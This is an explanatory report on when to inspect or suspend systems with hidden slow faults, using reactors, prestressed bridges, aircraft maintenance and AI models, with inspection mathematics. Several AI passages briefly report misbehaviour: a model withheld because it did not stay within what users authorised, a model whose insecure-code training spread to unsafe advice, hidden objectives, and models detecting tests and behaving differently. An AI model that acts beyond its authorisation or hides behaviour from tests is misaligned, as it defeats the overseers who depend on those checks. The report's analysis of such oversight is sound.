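# Deciding whether to suspend systems with slow, hard-to-inspect hidden failures

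## Slow hidden failures and the choices they leave

Some systems can be faulty for years while they work normally. Cracks can grow in the welds of a reactor's pressure vessel. A prestressed concrete bridge depends on tensioned steel cables inside the concrete, and these can fail one by one while the bridge carries everyday traffic. An artificial intelligence (AI) model in public use can answer millions of routine questions well and still have a flaw that only an unusual request exposes. In each case, an operator or regulator has to decide whether to keep the system running, limit its operation, or stop it for inspection.

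The decision is hard because the proof that would justify stopping a system often can't be obtained until it has stopped. Inspectors cannot reach most of a reactor vessel while the reactor runs, and nobody can look at a cable buried in a bridge's concrete without cutting into it. At the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, workers found a deep cavity in the vessel's lid only during a shutdown that the operator had managed to postpone. But an owner who stops a system and finds nothing has paid for an outage and will have a harder time arguing for the next one.

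### Hidden failures and potential failures

Much of the vocabulary comes from airline maintenance. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, which United Airlines produced for the US Department of Defense, Nowlan and Heap (1978) call a function hidden if the crew would not notice its loss during their normal duties. A hidden failure, then, is a fault that does not show in normal operation. People find it through a check or when they need the system and it fails.

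A seized standby pump is the clearest example of a hidden failure. If a pump that circulates water all day stops, somebody soon notices. A maintenance appendix from Sandoval County, New Mexico (2017) contrasts that case with a sump pump, which runs only when water rises, and only a test can show whether it works. Nowlan and Heap use examples from the aircraft engine. The fire detector is always active but gives no sign if it stops sensing, and the extinguisher is not used until there is a fire.

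A hidden failure does harm only when something else fails too. Nowlan and Heap give the example of two items, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a given flight, where losing both would be a disaster. If both work at takeoff, the chance of losing both is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If one has already failed without anyone on board knowing, the chance is 1 in 100, a hundred times higher.

A potential failure is a fault that can be caught before the part fails. Nowlan and Heap explain this with a fatigue crack. A metal part is strongest when new and slowly loses strength under repeated loads until a crack appears. It then weakens faster, and at some critical crack length it can no longer carry its load. After the crack becomes detectable and before the part breaks, an inspector can find the crack and take the part out of service. A crack growing in a weld is a potential failure.

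Nowlan and Heap reserve the term "potential failure" for a condition showing that failure is imminent. That definition suits an airline, which can replace a part overnight. For a bridge or a reactor vessel, where repair may take months, the more useful meaning is the earliest stage at which a check can detect the developing fault, before the system stops working. The time from that stage to failure limits how long the inspection interval (the time or use allowed between inspections) can safely be, and decision theorists have formulas for choosing the interval. A potential failure such as a cracked weld is usually hidden too, but "hidden" describes who can see the fault, while "potential" describes how far it has progressed.

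### Slow, hard to see, sudden

Slow damage, hard-to-observe damage and sudden final failure are separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. An aircraft tyre wears slowly but in plain view. The standby pump's failure is hidden, but the pump may have seized overnight. An undamaged wing joint can break suddenly in a tornado.

Loose turbine blades come closer to the bad combination. Nowlan and Heap say the engine runs normally with loose blades, so the crew has no reason to suspect a problem until a blade separates. A mechanic can find the looseness only with the engine off, by turning the turbine slowly by hand and feeling the blades with a rubber or plastic probe.

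The Carola Bridge in Dresden had all three properties. Part of it collapsed without warning on 11 September 2024. The engineer Steffen Marx traced the collapse to corrosion of the steel during construction, with added fatigue from decades of traffic (TU Dresden, 2024). More than 68% of the cables in the fallen section were severely damaged, according to the trade site Bridgeweb, and the investigation concluded that usual inspections could not have predicted the collapse. The mechanism, stress corrosion cracking, can snap a wire under tension while its surface shows no corrosion, according to Bridgeweb's account of an older type of German prestressing steel.

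Thirty years without a failure, a record that owners of such systems naturally cite, is compatible with a yearly chance of failure of nearly 1 in 10. This holds even on the generous assumptions that the chance of failure, p, is the same every year and that the years are independent. At the usual 95% confidence, the record rules out only values of p that would give thirty years without failure less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 puts the cutoff at about p = 0.095.

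And the assumptions are too generous, because growing damage makes later years riskier than earlier ones. A crack in a bridge might need forty years to reach its critical length. In year thirty-five, the cracked bridge and a sound one have identical operating records, so an owner can't tell from the records which one they have. The crack also keeps growing during each further year without a failure.

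In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman objected to the same kind of reasoning at NASA. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber sealing rings in the booster rockets, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. A test had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so the erosion was a sign of something nobody understood and could not be used to calculate a safety margin. He compared relying on the earlier successes to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

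Feynman still treated history as evidence. He took seriously a count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, while NASA management put the shuttle's chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. He argued that if the chance of disaster is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will produce near misses and damaged parts, as the shuttle's flights had. A record becomes informative when people can examine the parts after each run, which they can't do for a hidden fault that nobody can get at.

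A clean finding (an inspection result that reports no fault, or none that matters) also doesn't stay valid for long. Feynman's example is a limit of 1,375 seconds of full-power running for certain turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. A crack had turned up at 1,375 seconds, and NASA justified the limit on the ground that none had turned up earlier. But the last clean inspection before that was at 1,100 seconds, so the crack could have started at any point in between. Later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds.

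### Continue, restrict, inspect or suspend

Whoever is responsible for a system that may have a hidden fault has four choices.

- Continue: keep using it as before.
- Restrict: keep using it with less load, fewer functions or closer watch.
- Inspect: make a deliberate check for the fault, which can mean anything from an ultrasonic scan of a weld to an audit of an AI model.
- Suspend: take it out of use until it meets stated conditions.

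Real decisions often combine these choices. The Maritime Executive's *Slowly Collapsing Bridge Disrupts River Navigation in Dresden* reports that the bridge's surviving spans have similar corrosion and that the city installed acoustic monitoring to keep shipping safe until demolition. This monitoring is a form of restriction. When another prestressed component broke, river traffic stopped for a time, which is suspension.

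Airlines write such combinations down in advance. Nowlan and Heap reproduce one instruction for checking the bolts that hold an air seal inside an engine. Broken bolts stay trapped and rattle, so the mechanic turns the fan slowly and counts the rattles. With three or fewer broken bolts, the engine may stay in service. With four or more, it may keep flying, but somebody must look inside within 75 hours. For burnt guide vanes in the same type of engine, the permitted time to the next inspection falls from 600 hours to 200, 75 and finally 30 as the damage gets worse. An airline may use the 30-hour allowance only once, to fly the aircraft home.

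Deferral means carrying out a due inspection later, or lengthening the interval for good. The system keeps running in the meantime and the evidence for its safety gets older, so deferral is a form of continuing, even though it tends to look like a scheduling matter. It can still be reasonable. Nowlan and Heap's brake instructions let an airline put off replacing a worn brake, with approval, as long as the wear pin is longer than 13/64 of an inch. Below that length, the airline must replace the brake immediately. The allowance is defensible because engineers know roughly how fast brakes wear and can measure how much is left, neither of which was true of the cables in the Carola Bridge.

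Who decides whether to suspend a system varies by industry. In the airlines Nowlan and Heap describe, maintenance controllers advise a crew in flight whether to land soon or carry on, with or without restrictions, while a board of Federal Aviation Administration inspectors approves the initial maintenance programme for each new airliner. Responsibility is similarly split in nuclear power, where the operator runs the plant and knows it best, and the regulator can order it to shut. With AI, the operator has mostly decided alone. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its developer conference. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that the company did so because its own tests had found that the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. Because the model had not yet been released, this was an easier decision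 than withdrawing one that people already depend on.

### Three kinds of fault in AI systems

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are useful. After release, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer replaces them. The full system also includes ordinary software around the weights, with standing instructions, settings, memory and connections to other programs. Developers test the whole system before release. But *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that most such testing happens in controlled environments that cannot account for real use. It also notes that the same input can produce different outputs at different times.

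One kind of fault that tests miss is drift, a change over time in a deployed system's inputs, setting or behaviour that makes its test results a poor guide to its current performance. For example, a model trained on last year's data to flag fraudulent card payments may become slightly less accurate each month as shoppers and criminals change their habits. The system doesn't crash, so the decline goes unnoticed until somebody compares the flags with the payments that turned out to be fraudulent.

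An update can also introduce a defect overnight. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a March 2026 change to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The change was meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users complained of forgetfulness and repetition. The change had passed human review, automated review and several layers of tests, and the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal user feedback.

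The hardest fault to find is probably a tendency that the model acquired in training but ordinary tests do not reveal. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* mentions a model that developers had trained to give insecure coding advice and that later gave unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. Testing only its coding would have missed those instructions. Even a deliberate search can fail. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to detect a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

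Unlike a weld, a model can also recognize that it is probably being tested. This is usually called evaluation awareness, and it makes a good test result weaker evidence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

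### Where the comparison with metal fatigue fails

Of these faults, only drift grows gradually, as a crack does. A defect from an update is fully present as soon as the update is installed, and a learned tendency is present from the day of release, though both can take a long time to discover.

Even with drift, the change is often in the world around the model, because fixed weights do not wear out. There is therefore no age at which engineers should expect them to fail. Heavy use matters only because it gives a rare triggering request more chances to appear. Inspecting a turbine after a set number of hours in service makes sense, but the same schedule has no obvious basis for a model. A new version, a new group of users or a new connection to other software seems a better reason for a check. Rao and colleagues list the right frequency of monitoring among the field's open questions.

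Copies of a model also differ from copies of an aircraft part. Nowlan and Heap illustrate how two nominally identical parts can fail at 850 and 1,300 hours because they start with slightly different strength and meet different stresses. The first part to fail in a fleet therefore gives some warning about the others. Copies of a model have identical weights, so a fault in the weights is present in all of them at once. This makes it possible to find the fault in every copy by finding it in one, but it also undermines redundancy. The 1 in 10,000 figure for losing two aircraft items depends on their failing independently. If a second copy of a model checks the first one's work, it may well miss the first one's mistakes, and the chance of both failing could then be close to 1 in 100.

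Faults in the surrounding software can be patchier. Anthropic traced that spring's complaints to three separate changes, each of which affected a different slice of its traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, which made the causes harder to find.

Unlike a bridge owner, a developer can test one copy of a model while the others keep serving users, so inspecting the model doesn't require suspending it. But the tested copy may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently from the copies in use.

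Finally, stopping can be quick. A developer that hosts its own model can roll it or its configuration back to an earlier version in minutes, whereas closing and repairing a bridge takes months. Most of the delay is in noticing the failure. Anthropic took 34, 15 and 4 days to undo or fix its three changes. In an earlier case, which the programmer Simon Willison recorded in August 2025, a faulty upgrade to the software that serves the models degraded one Claude model for 56.5 hours before the company rolled it back.

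If a developer can suspend a system with little disruption by returning to an earlier version, that should weaken the usual argument for keeping it running, which is that a suspicion does not justify risking an outage. Returning to an earlier version does not help if that version has the same learned tendency. Developers also cannot suspend open-weight models this way, because anyone can download the weights and, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, nobody can recall them after release. A developer who finds a fault in such a model can publish a warning or a corrected version, but cannot restrict or suspend the copies that other people already run.

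## What decision theory says about when to inspect and when to stop

Hidden failures are common enough that engineers have standard calculations for them. *Failure-Finding Frequency for a Repairable System subject to Hidden Failures*, a paper by Lienhardt, Hugues and colleagues from Airbus and a university in Toulouse, cites an estimate that up to 40% of the ways a complex industrial system can fail are hidden. By the same estimate, up to a third of the tasks in a good maintenance programme are checks for failures that have already happened. How often to check depends on whether the fault occurs at random or grows over time.

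### Devices that fail at random

Take a smoke detector that can fail at any moment, without warning, and is no more likely to fail when old than when new. Call its mean life M and the time between checks T. If T is much shorter than M, the chance that the detector fails during one interval is about T/M. The failure is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so a failed detector stays dead, on average, for half an interval before the next check. The share of time for which it is dead is therefore about

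(T/M) × ½ = T/(2M).

An owner who can tolerate a dead detector for a share U of the time can rearrange this to get the failure-finding interval, T = 2 × M × U, where M is the detector's mean life. If M is 100 years and U is 1%, T is 2 years.

Nowlan and Heap give a similar example of a device with a mean life of 2,000 hours that is checked every 500. It has a 0.78 chance of surviving 500 hours. Averaging that with the 1.00 at the start of the interval gives 0.89, so the device is not working about 11% of the time. The short formula gives 12.5%, which is slightly too high because 500 hours is not very short compared with 2,000. Nowlan and Heap say planners often aim for a device that works 95% of the time when safety is not at stake, which here would mean checking it every 200 hours. Airlines test an engine's fire-warning system, where safety is at stake, before every flight.

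The share of time a device can tolerably be dead depends on how often somebody needs it. If a fire breaks out once in 50 years and the detector is dead 1% of the time, a fire goes undetected about once in 5,000 years. An owner can also choose the inspection interval by cost. Lienhardt and colleagues do this for aircraft parts, minimising the combined cost of checks and breakdowns while keeping the risk of a breakdown under a set limit.

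In a simplified version, a device with a mean life of M years is checked every T years. Each check costs c, the device is needed d times a year, and each time it is needed but dead, the loss is L. The yearly cost is then c/T + d × L × T/(2M). Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second, and the sum is lowest where the two are equal, at T = √(2Mc/(dL)). For a $1,000 check, one fire in 50 years, a $10 million loss and a mean life of 100 years, the best interval is one year.

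All of this requires a figure for M, which can't be estimated from a single device that has never failed but can be estimated from a fleet. If inspectors check 1,000 detectors every two years and find 20 dead, then 2% fail in two years and the mean life is about 100 years. Mengert, Davin and Weinstock (1996), in *Procedure to Establish Inspection Intervals of Regularly Maintained In-Service Units*, turned this into a method for the US Federal Railroad Administration. The operator uses the share of units found failed to reset the interval so that, for example, there is 95% confidence that no more than 5% are dead at any time. In their example of a building with 12,000 light bulbs, the interval drops from 12 months to 7. The method assumes a large population of similar units that fail at a constant random rate, so it does not suit the owner of a single ageing bridge, who has no such population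 and whose bridge does not have a constant failure rate.

### Faults that grow

How often to inspect a part for cracks depends mainly on the warning time, which is the time between when an inspection could first detect a crack and when the part breaks. The part's mean life hardly matters. A part that lasts 100 years on average, but whose cracks become detectable only six months before it breaks, needs to be inspected more often than every six months.

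Nowlan and Heap set three requirements for relying on this kind of inspection. Engineers must be able to detect that the part is losing strength, they must be able to define a specific condition that counts as a potential failure, and the time from that condition to failure must be reasonably consistent.

When those conditions hold, the interval should fit well within the warning time. If cracks are detectable at least six years before a part breaks and a repair takes a year to arrange, inspectors have at least five years to find each crack. Inspecting every five years gives them one chance to find it in time, and inspecting every two and a half years gives them two. If each inspection finds 70% of such cracks and misses are independent from one inspection to the next, one inspection leaves 30% of the cracks undiscovered and two leave 9%. The planner should use the shortest plausible warning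 time, because an interval based on the average will be too long for the cracks that grow fastest.

If the warning time is unpredictable, inspection can't control the risk. Nowlan and Heap's alternative is to retire a critical aircraft part at a fixed age. Manufacturers usually set that age by dividing the part's average life in tests by a large, arbitrary factor, sometimes as high as 3 or 4. Neither inspection nor a fixed retirement age works for a harmful tendency that an AI model learned in training.

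### What a clean finding is worth

The calculation that put a limit on a bridge's yearly chance of failure also works for samples. If an inspector examines n randomly chosen items and finds no fault, the 95% upper bound on the share of faulty items, f, satisfies (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, f is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 300 items have no faults, the bound is about 1%.

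This assumes that the inspector recognises every fault. If the method has a probability of detection p below 1, a sample reveals a fault with probability f × p, and the bound rises to 3/(np). With p = 0.3, the same 300 clean samples support a bound of 3.3%, and the inspector would need 1,000 clean samples to get back to 1%. The estimate of p has to come from trials on items with known faults, because a routine inspection leaves no record of what it missed.

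The samples must also come from the right population. A reviewer who reads 300 ordinary answers from an AI model has a 97% chance of missing a fault that one request in 10,000 triggers. At a million requests a day, that fault would appear about 100 times.

Bayes' rule converts the chance that a system has a fault before a check (the prior) into the chance after it. If 100 of 1,000 similar systems have the fault, the prior is 10%. A check that detects 90% of faults finds 90 of the faulty systems and misses 10. If it raises no false alarms, it also passes the 900 sound ones. Of the 910 systems that pass, 10 are faulty, so the chance of a fault after a clean finding is about 1.1%.

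A clean finding also loses value with time, because new faults can develop. The last column below gives the time until the chance of a fault is back at 10%, assuming that 2% of sound systems develop the fault each year.

| Probability of detection | Chance of a fault after one clean check | Time until the chance is 10% again |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 4.7 years |
| 50% | 5.3% | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 9.1% | 6 months |

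So an owner who wants to keep the chance of a fault below 10% can wait more than four years after a good check but only six months after a poor one, even though neither check found a fault.

Repeating a poor check helps if each miss is an accident, such as a moment's inattention. At 50% detection, a second independent clean check then lowers the chance of a fault from 5.3% to 2.7%, and a fifth brings it to 0.3%. But a method can also have 50% detection because it always finds half of the faults and never finds the rest, perhaps because they lie where the probe does not reach. In that case, the first clean check rules out the detectable half and lowers the chance to 5.3%, and repeating the check does not lower it further.

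Pollock and Alden (1995), in *Machine Monitoring Using Probability Thresholds and System Operating Characteristics*, treat the extreme case of a signal that looks the same whether the machine is good or bad. With such a signal, the estimated probability that the machine is bad depends only on the machine's age, and it rises with every period since the last real check. Ten clean reports from one method may therefore provide little more evidence than one, while a different method with the same detection rate can add much more. Evaluation awareness creates the same problem for AI models, because further tests that a model recognises as tests share the same blind spot.

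### The cost of waiting

Suppose that an operator suspects a fault in a plant whose next planned shutdown is seven weeks away. The chance that the fault exists is 10%. If it exists, the chance of a disaster is 0.2% in each week of running, and a disaster would cost $10 billion. The expected cost of waiting is

0.10 × 0.002 × 7 × $10 billion = $14 million.

The operator should compare this with the cost of a separate early shutdown, which waiting would save. On average, waiting is cheaper if that shutdown would cost $20 million, but stopping now is cheaper if it would cost $10 million.

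The chance of a fault is usually the number in the calculation that people know least about, and the expected cost of waiting is proportional to it. That cost is $1.4 million if the chance is 1% and $70 million if it is 50%. If an early shutdown costs $20 million, the two choices break even at a chance of about 14%. An operator who thinks the chance is 10% and a regulator who thinks it is 20% will therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same formula, and an inspection record of doubtful quality may not show which of them is right.

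They may also disagree about the loss. If the operator's liability is capped at $1 billion and other people bear the rest, the operator's expected cost of waiting is only $1.4 million, but it still keeps the whole saving.

Seven deferrals in a row, or 49 weeks, carry an expected cost of about $93 million, although each one looked affordable when the operator considered it alone. Surviving those weeks is also weak evidence that the plant is sound. A faulty plant would have had a 91% chance of getting through them, so the estimated probability of a fault falls only from 10% to 9.2%. If the fault is a growing crack, the assumed 0.2% weekly chance of failure is too low for the later weeks.

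### Planning with a hidden state

The waiting calculation covers one choice, but owners choose repeatedly, and each choice affects what they will know at the next one. The standard mathematical model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the system's next condition depends only on its present condition and on what the owner does, and "partially observable" means that the owner sees only imperfect signs of that condition. Planning has five steps.

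1. Hidden state. The planner lists the conditions the system could be in, such as sound, cracked and failed, and estimates the chance of moving from one to another in a year under each possible action.
2. Belief. The planner gives each condition a probability. For a system that is either sound or cracked, the belief is one number, such as a 5% chance of a crack.
3. Prediction. As a year passes, the belief moves according to the model of deterioration. If 2% of sound systems crack each year, 5% becomes 6.9%.
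4. Update. If there is an inspection, Bayes' rule adjusts the belief. A clean check with 50% detection lowers 6.9% to 3.6%.
5. Action. The planner picks the action with the lowest expected total cost, counting later years as well as this one.

The last step needs an equation, because the cost of later years depends on later choices. If V(b) is the lowest achievable expected cost starting from belief b, then

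V(b) = minimum over actions a of [ C(b, a) + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b′) ].

C(b, a) is the expected cost this year, including the risk of failure. The sum runs over the possible inspection results o, each weighted by its probability, and b′ is the belief after that result. The discount factor γ, often about 0.95 a year, makes later costs count for less. A computer solves the equation for many beliefs at once, and the solution is a policy that assigns an action to every belief. When the belief is a single number, the policy can be as simple as carrying on below a threshold and stopping to check above it.

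Pollock and Alden study such a threshold for a factory machine that is either good or bad. Stopping it too readily wastes production time on false alarms, while stopping it too late produces scrap. If the machine's chance of going bad is the same in every period, a single threshold gives the shortest detection delay for any given rate of false alarms. In one of their examples, any threshold above about 21% could be replaced by a lower one that yielded as many good parts and less scrap.

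Under their formula, an owner who has no useful signals between checks and stops at a threshold p* should expect 1/p* − 1 false alarms for each real fault, or nine at a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, most stops will find nothing even if the owner has estimated the risk perfectly, which makes a shutdown awkward to defend. Ten stops in a row would all find nothing about 35% of the time, so a short run of shutdowns that found no fault is poor evidence that the threshold was too cautious.

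How much a full POMDP saves over a fixed timetable depends on the costs. *Optimal Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Components* (Morato, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2020) simulated a fatigue crack in a steel part with a 30-year life. The part fails when the crack grows through its 20-millimetre thickness. The inspection is fairly poor, with a 12% chance of detecting a 1-millimetre crack and a 63% chance of detecting an 8-millimetre one. The study compared the POMDP policy with the best timetable of evenly spaced inspections, in which every detection led to a repair. Costs are in arbitrary units.

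| Cost of an inspection, a repair and a failure | Best fixed schedule | Expected cost of fixed schedule | Expected cost of POMDP policy | Extra cost of fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 100 and 10,000 | Every 4 years | 69.17 | 58.35 | 18% |
| 1, 50 and 1,000 | Every 11 years | 17.06 | 12.45 | 37% |
| 1, 10 and 100 | No inspections | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0% |

In the last row, inspections and repairs are so expensive compared with a failure that the best plan under either method is to leave the part alone.

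The 37% overstates the need for advanced mathematics, because much of the saving came from a simple rule that a maintenance manager could apply. Morato and colleagues noticed that the POMDP policy often called for a second inspection after a detection, with a repair only if the second inspection also found a crack. When they added this rule to the simpler plans in simulation, a fixed schedule of one inspection every five years cost 14% more than the POMDP policy, and a plan that inspected whenever the estimated yearly failure risk reached a set level cost 7% more.

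In *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*, Bismut and Straub (2021) cite earlier work in which simple rules for single components came very close to the POMDP optimum. They favour such rules for whole structures because a large structure can have 10¹⁰⁰ or more combinations of component conditions, too many for the usual POMDP methods. In practice, the theory may be used to find a good simple rule and to show roughly how far it falls short of the optimum.

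### What information is worth

The value of information is the amount by which an observation lowers the expected cost of the best plan. In the waiting example, with a 10% chance of a fault and a $20 million early shutdown, the best plan without further information is to wait, at an expected cost of $14 million. Suppose the operator could learn for certain, without stopping, whether the fault is there. The operator would then pay $20 million to stop in the 10% of cases with a fault and nothing in the rest. The expected cost would be $2 million, so perfect information is worth $12 million.

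An imperfect check is worth less. With no false alarms, a check with a 50% chance of detecting a failure is worth $6 million, and one with a 10% chance is worth $1.2 million. The total cost of a check, including any lost production, should not exceed its value to the operator.

Information is also worth less when the decision is already clear. If the chance of a fault were 90%, the operator would stop anyway, and perfect information would be worth only $2 million, the expected saving from not stopping a sound plant. Perfect information is worth most, about $17 million, when the chance of a fault is near the break-even point of 14%. A check is worth nothing if the operator intends to keep running the plant regardless of the result.

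*Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi, 2019) calculated these values for a simulated structure with three deteriorating components, each in one of three conditions. Perfect information was worth about 25% of the lifetime cost of the best plan that never inspects. When an inspection identified the right condition less than about 60% of the time, the best policy was not to inspect at all. Replacing optional inspections with permanent monitoring of the same accuracy was worth between 3% and 11% of the lifetime cost, increasing with accuracy.

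Andriotis and colleagues also prove that information never has negative value for someone who follows the optimal policy. It can have negative value for someone who follows a fixed rule, so better inspection may not improve results unless the rule is reconsidered too. The researchers tested the rule "repair a component when it appears to be in the worst condition, and otherwise do nothing". The lifetime cost was 665.09 with observations that were right 96% of the time and 665.94 with perfect observations. The difference is tiny, though larger than the statistical error of about 0.22. A likely reason is that the mistaken readings sometimes led to repairs that the rule would otherwise have delayed.

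### When stopping is itself a risk

Stopping a reactor early can be dangerous as well as expensive, whereas the early stops discussed so far only cost money. A shutdown can disturb the flow of cooling water, and it may need the equipment whose failure led to the shutdown.

On 12 February 1982, Unit 1 of the McGuire nuclear plant in North Carolina lost the pumps that inject emergency water into the reactor at high pressure. The plant's operating rules required a fairly rapid shutdown when certain safety equipment was out of service. A regional office of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked whether such rules might make a plant less safe. *Issue 59*, an entry in the NRC's catalogue of generic safety issues, records an attempt to answer that question quantitatively.

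The analysts imagined a boiling water reactor that had lost both of its high-pressure backup water systems. The main danger was that it would then lose its normal water supply, the feedwater, as well. They estimated a 0.0025 chance that a shutdown would cause this loss. From records, they estimated that a reactor that kept running would lose feedwater 0.58 times a year, or 0.0016 times a day. The core damage frequency, the estimated yearly rate of accidents that would damage the reactor's core, was 3.5 in a million for an immediate shutdown and 2.2 in a million for continuing to run during a one-day repair.

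Continuing to run therefore looked safer, but only slightly. If the repair took a day and a half, the risk of continuing rose to 3.2 in a million. If it took two days, the risk was 4.3 in a million, and shutting down was safer.

Which option looked safer also depended on how the analysts rounded one number. They derived the 0.0025 from a recorded 0.07 feedwater disturbances a year during startups and shutdowns, spread over about 12 shutdowns a year. That is 0.006 per shutdown, which they rounded up to 0.01. They then halved it twice, based on assumptions about how many disturbances happen during shutdown and how many cause a complete loss. Without the rounding, the figure for an immediate shutdown would be about 2.0 in a million, lower than for even one day of running.

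While the question was open, the NRC issued a rule that let operators depart from their licence conditions in an emergency, and it decided that detailed guidance on when to do so was not feasible. Its staff concluded that the rule dealt with most of the safety concern and treated the rest as a matter of regulatory burden. The NRC later closed the issue without settling the question or doing further work.

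*Issue 59* fairly warns that shutting down isn't always safe, but it gives little support for delaying a shutdown for long. A shutdown adds risk once, but running with broken equipment adds risk every day. On the same figures, the chance of losing feedwater over seven weeks of running would be about 0.08, some thirty times the chance from one shutdown. The argument for continuing to run applies to a known failure that workers can repair within a day or so, not to a suspected crack that nobody can examine until the reactor stops.

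### Failures the model leaves out

Every calculation above starts from a list of ways the system can fail. Bismut and Straub's first premise is that the analyst has a model of the deterioration, the loads and the structure's response, though they acknowledge that engineers can predict deterioration only to a limited extent because materials and surroundings vary. The theory handles uncertainty about how fast a known crack grows well, because the planner can start with a range of growth rates and use inspections to narrow it. But if a mechanism is missing from the list, the model gives it zero probability, and no inspection result can raise that probability because Bayes' rule updates it by multiplication.

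Suppose a planner's model includes only cracks, with a 10% prior, and each check detects 90% of them. The system also has a 5% chance of a kind of corrosion that the model omits and the check cannot detect. After one clean check, the planner puts the chance of a fault at 1.1%, when it is actually about 6%. After two independent clean checks, the planner's estimate falls to 0.11%, but the true chance is 5.1%, about 46 times higher.

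If the corrosion is as dangerous as a crack, the expected cost of waiting seven weeks is about $7 million, but the planner estimates less than $200,000. Each further clean check makes the planner more confident but barely changes the real risk. Something like this happened at Davis-Besse, where the risk estimate left out the corrosion that ate into the reactor's lid.

More sophisticated planning does not fix this. Bismut and Straub recommend recalculating the plan whenever new inspection results arrive, and they prove that doing so can't raise the expected cost, as calculated from the model itself. Morato and colleagues likewise used one crack-growth model both to design and to score their policies, so they calculated their savings, up to about 27% of the cost of a fixed schedule, on the assumption that the model is right.

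A planner can reserve some probability for unlisted kinds of fault and assume that the usual checks would almost never detect them. With 5% in reserve, the estimated chance of a fault never falls much below 5%, however many checks come back clean. But the data don't determine the 5%, so a cautious regulator could choose 20% and justify stopping almost anything, while an operator could choose 0.1% and carry on as before. Stating the reserve at least makes the disagreement explicit, and both sides then have to defend their number.

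Besides checks for specific faults, airlines have a cheaper defence, which Nowlan and Heap describe as general inspections of each zone of an aircraft. Mechanics look for loose parts, leaks and any other obvious damage. These inspections fail the usual tests for a maintenance task, because they do not target a known type of failure and there is no warning time from which to calculate how often to do them. Nowlan and Heap keep them anyway, arguing that they cost so little that finding even a few developing faults justifies the expense. That argument is weaker for a reactor vessel or a buried cable, where even a general inspection can require a shutdown.

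## Blind trials of whether an inspection finds the fault

Routine inspections leave no record of the faults they miss, so the probability of detection has to be measured in blind trials. The organisers make test pieces with faults in recorded positions, leave other stretches sound, and give the pieces to inspectors without saying which stretches have faults. They then compare each inspector's report with the recorded positions and count hits, misses and false alarms.

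False alarms matter as much as hits, because an inspector who marked the full length of every weld as cracked would detect every crack but tell the owner nothing about whether or where the welds were cracked.

Scoring involves some arbitrary choices. *Results of Blind Testing* (Meyer and Heasler, 2017) describes PARENT, a trial that the NRC organised with bodies in Finland, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. A crack counted as found if an inspector reported something within 10 mm of it. Under that rule, one procedure detected 58% of the cracks in its test. With a 15 mm allowance, it would have detected 79%, and its false-alarm rate would have fallen from 6% to 2%, because several near misses had counted as both missed cracks and false alarms.

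The record of the flaws in the test pieces can also be wrong. A 1986 analysis of an earlier weld trial, from the US standards agency now called NIST, found that the method for making artificial cracks did not reliably produce the intended dimensions. The PARENT organisers cut up some of their own blocks and found that two cracks meant to run along the pipe extended further around it.

### From hits and misses to a curve

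A single detection rate lumps shallow cracks together with deep ones, so analysts usually estimate a separate rate for each depth. Each time a team examines a crack, the trial yields two facts: how deep the crack is, and whether the team found it. Meyer and Heasler fitted an S-shaped curve to these results:

POD(S) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁ + β₂S)).

POD is the probability of detection and S is the depth of the crack. β₁ sets the height of the curve at zero depth, and β₂ sets how steeply it rises. Given values for both, the formula gives each crack a probability of being found. The analyst multiplies together that probability for each hit and one minus it for each miss. The product is the probability of the trial's exact results, and a computer searches for the β₁ and β₂ that maximize it.

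For small pipe welds in PARENT, which teams examined from the outside, the published detection rates correspond to β₁ of about −2.7 and β₂ of about 0.35, with depth in millimetres. At a depth of 10 mm, the exponent is −0.8 and the probability of detection is 69%. At zero depth, the formula gives 6%, the chance of a false alarm on sound metal. The probability of detection reaches 50% at 7.7 mm and 90% at 14 mm. The pipe walls in these blocks were 35 and 39.5 mm thick, so a crack had to extend more than a third of the way through the wall before an average inspection had a 90% chance of finding it.

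It takes many cracks to demonstrate a high detection rate. To show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 90% of cracks of a given size, an inspector has to find 29 out of 29, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. The PARENT pipe-weld blocks contained only 50 cracks across all depths. Fitting a curve of detection rate against crack size makes better use of a small sample, because results at 8 mm help to estimate the rate at 10 mm, but only if the detection rate follows the assumed S-shape.

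### How far weld inspectors differ

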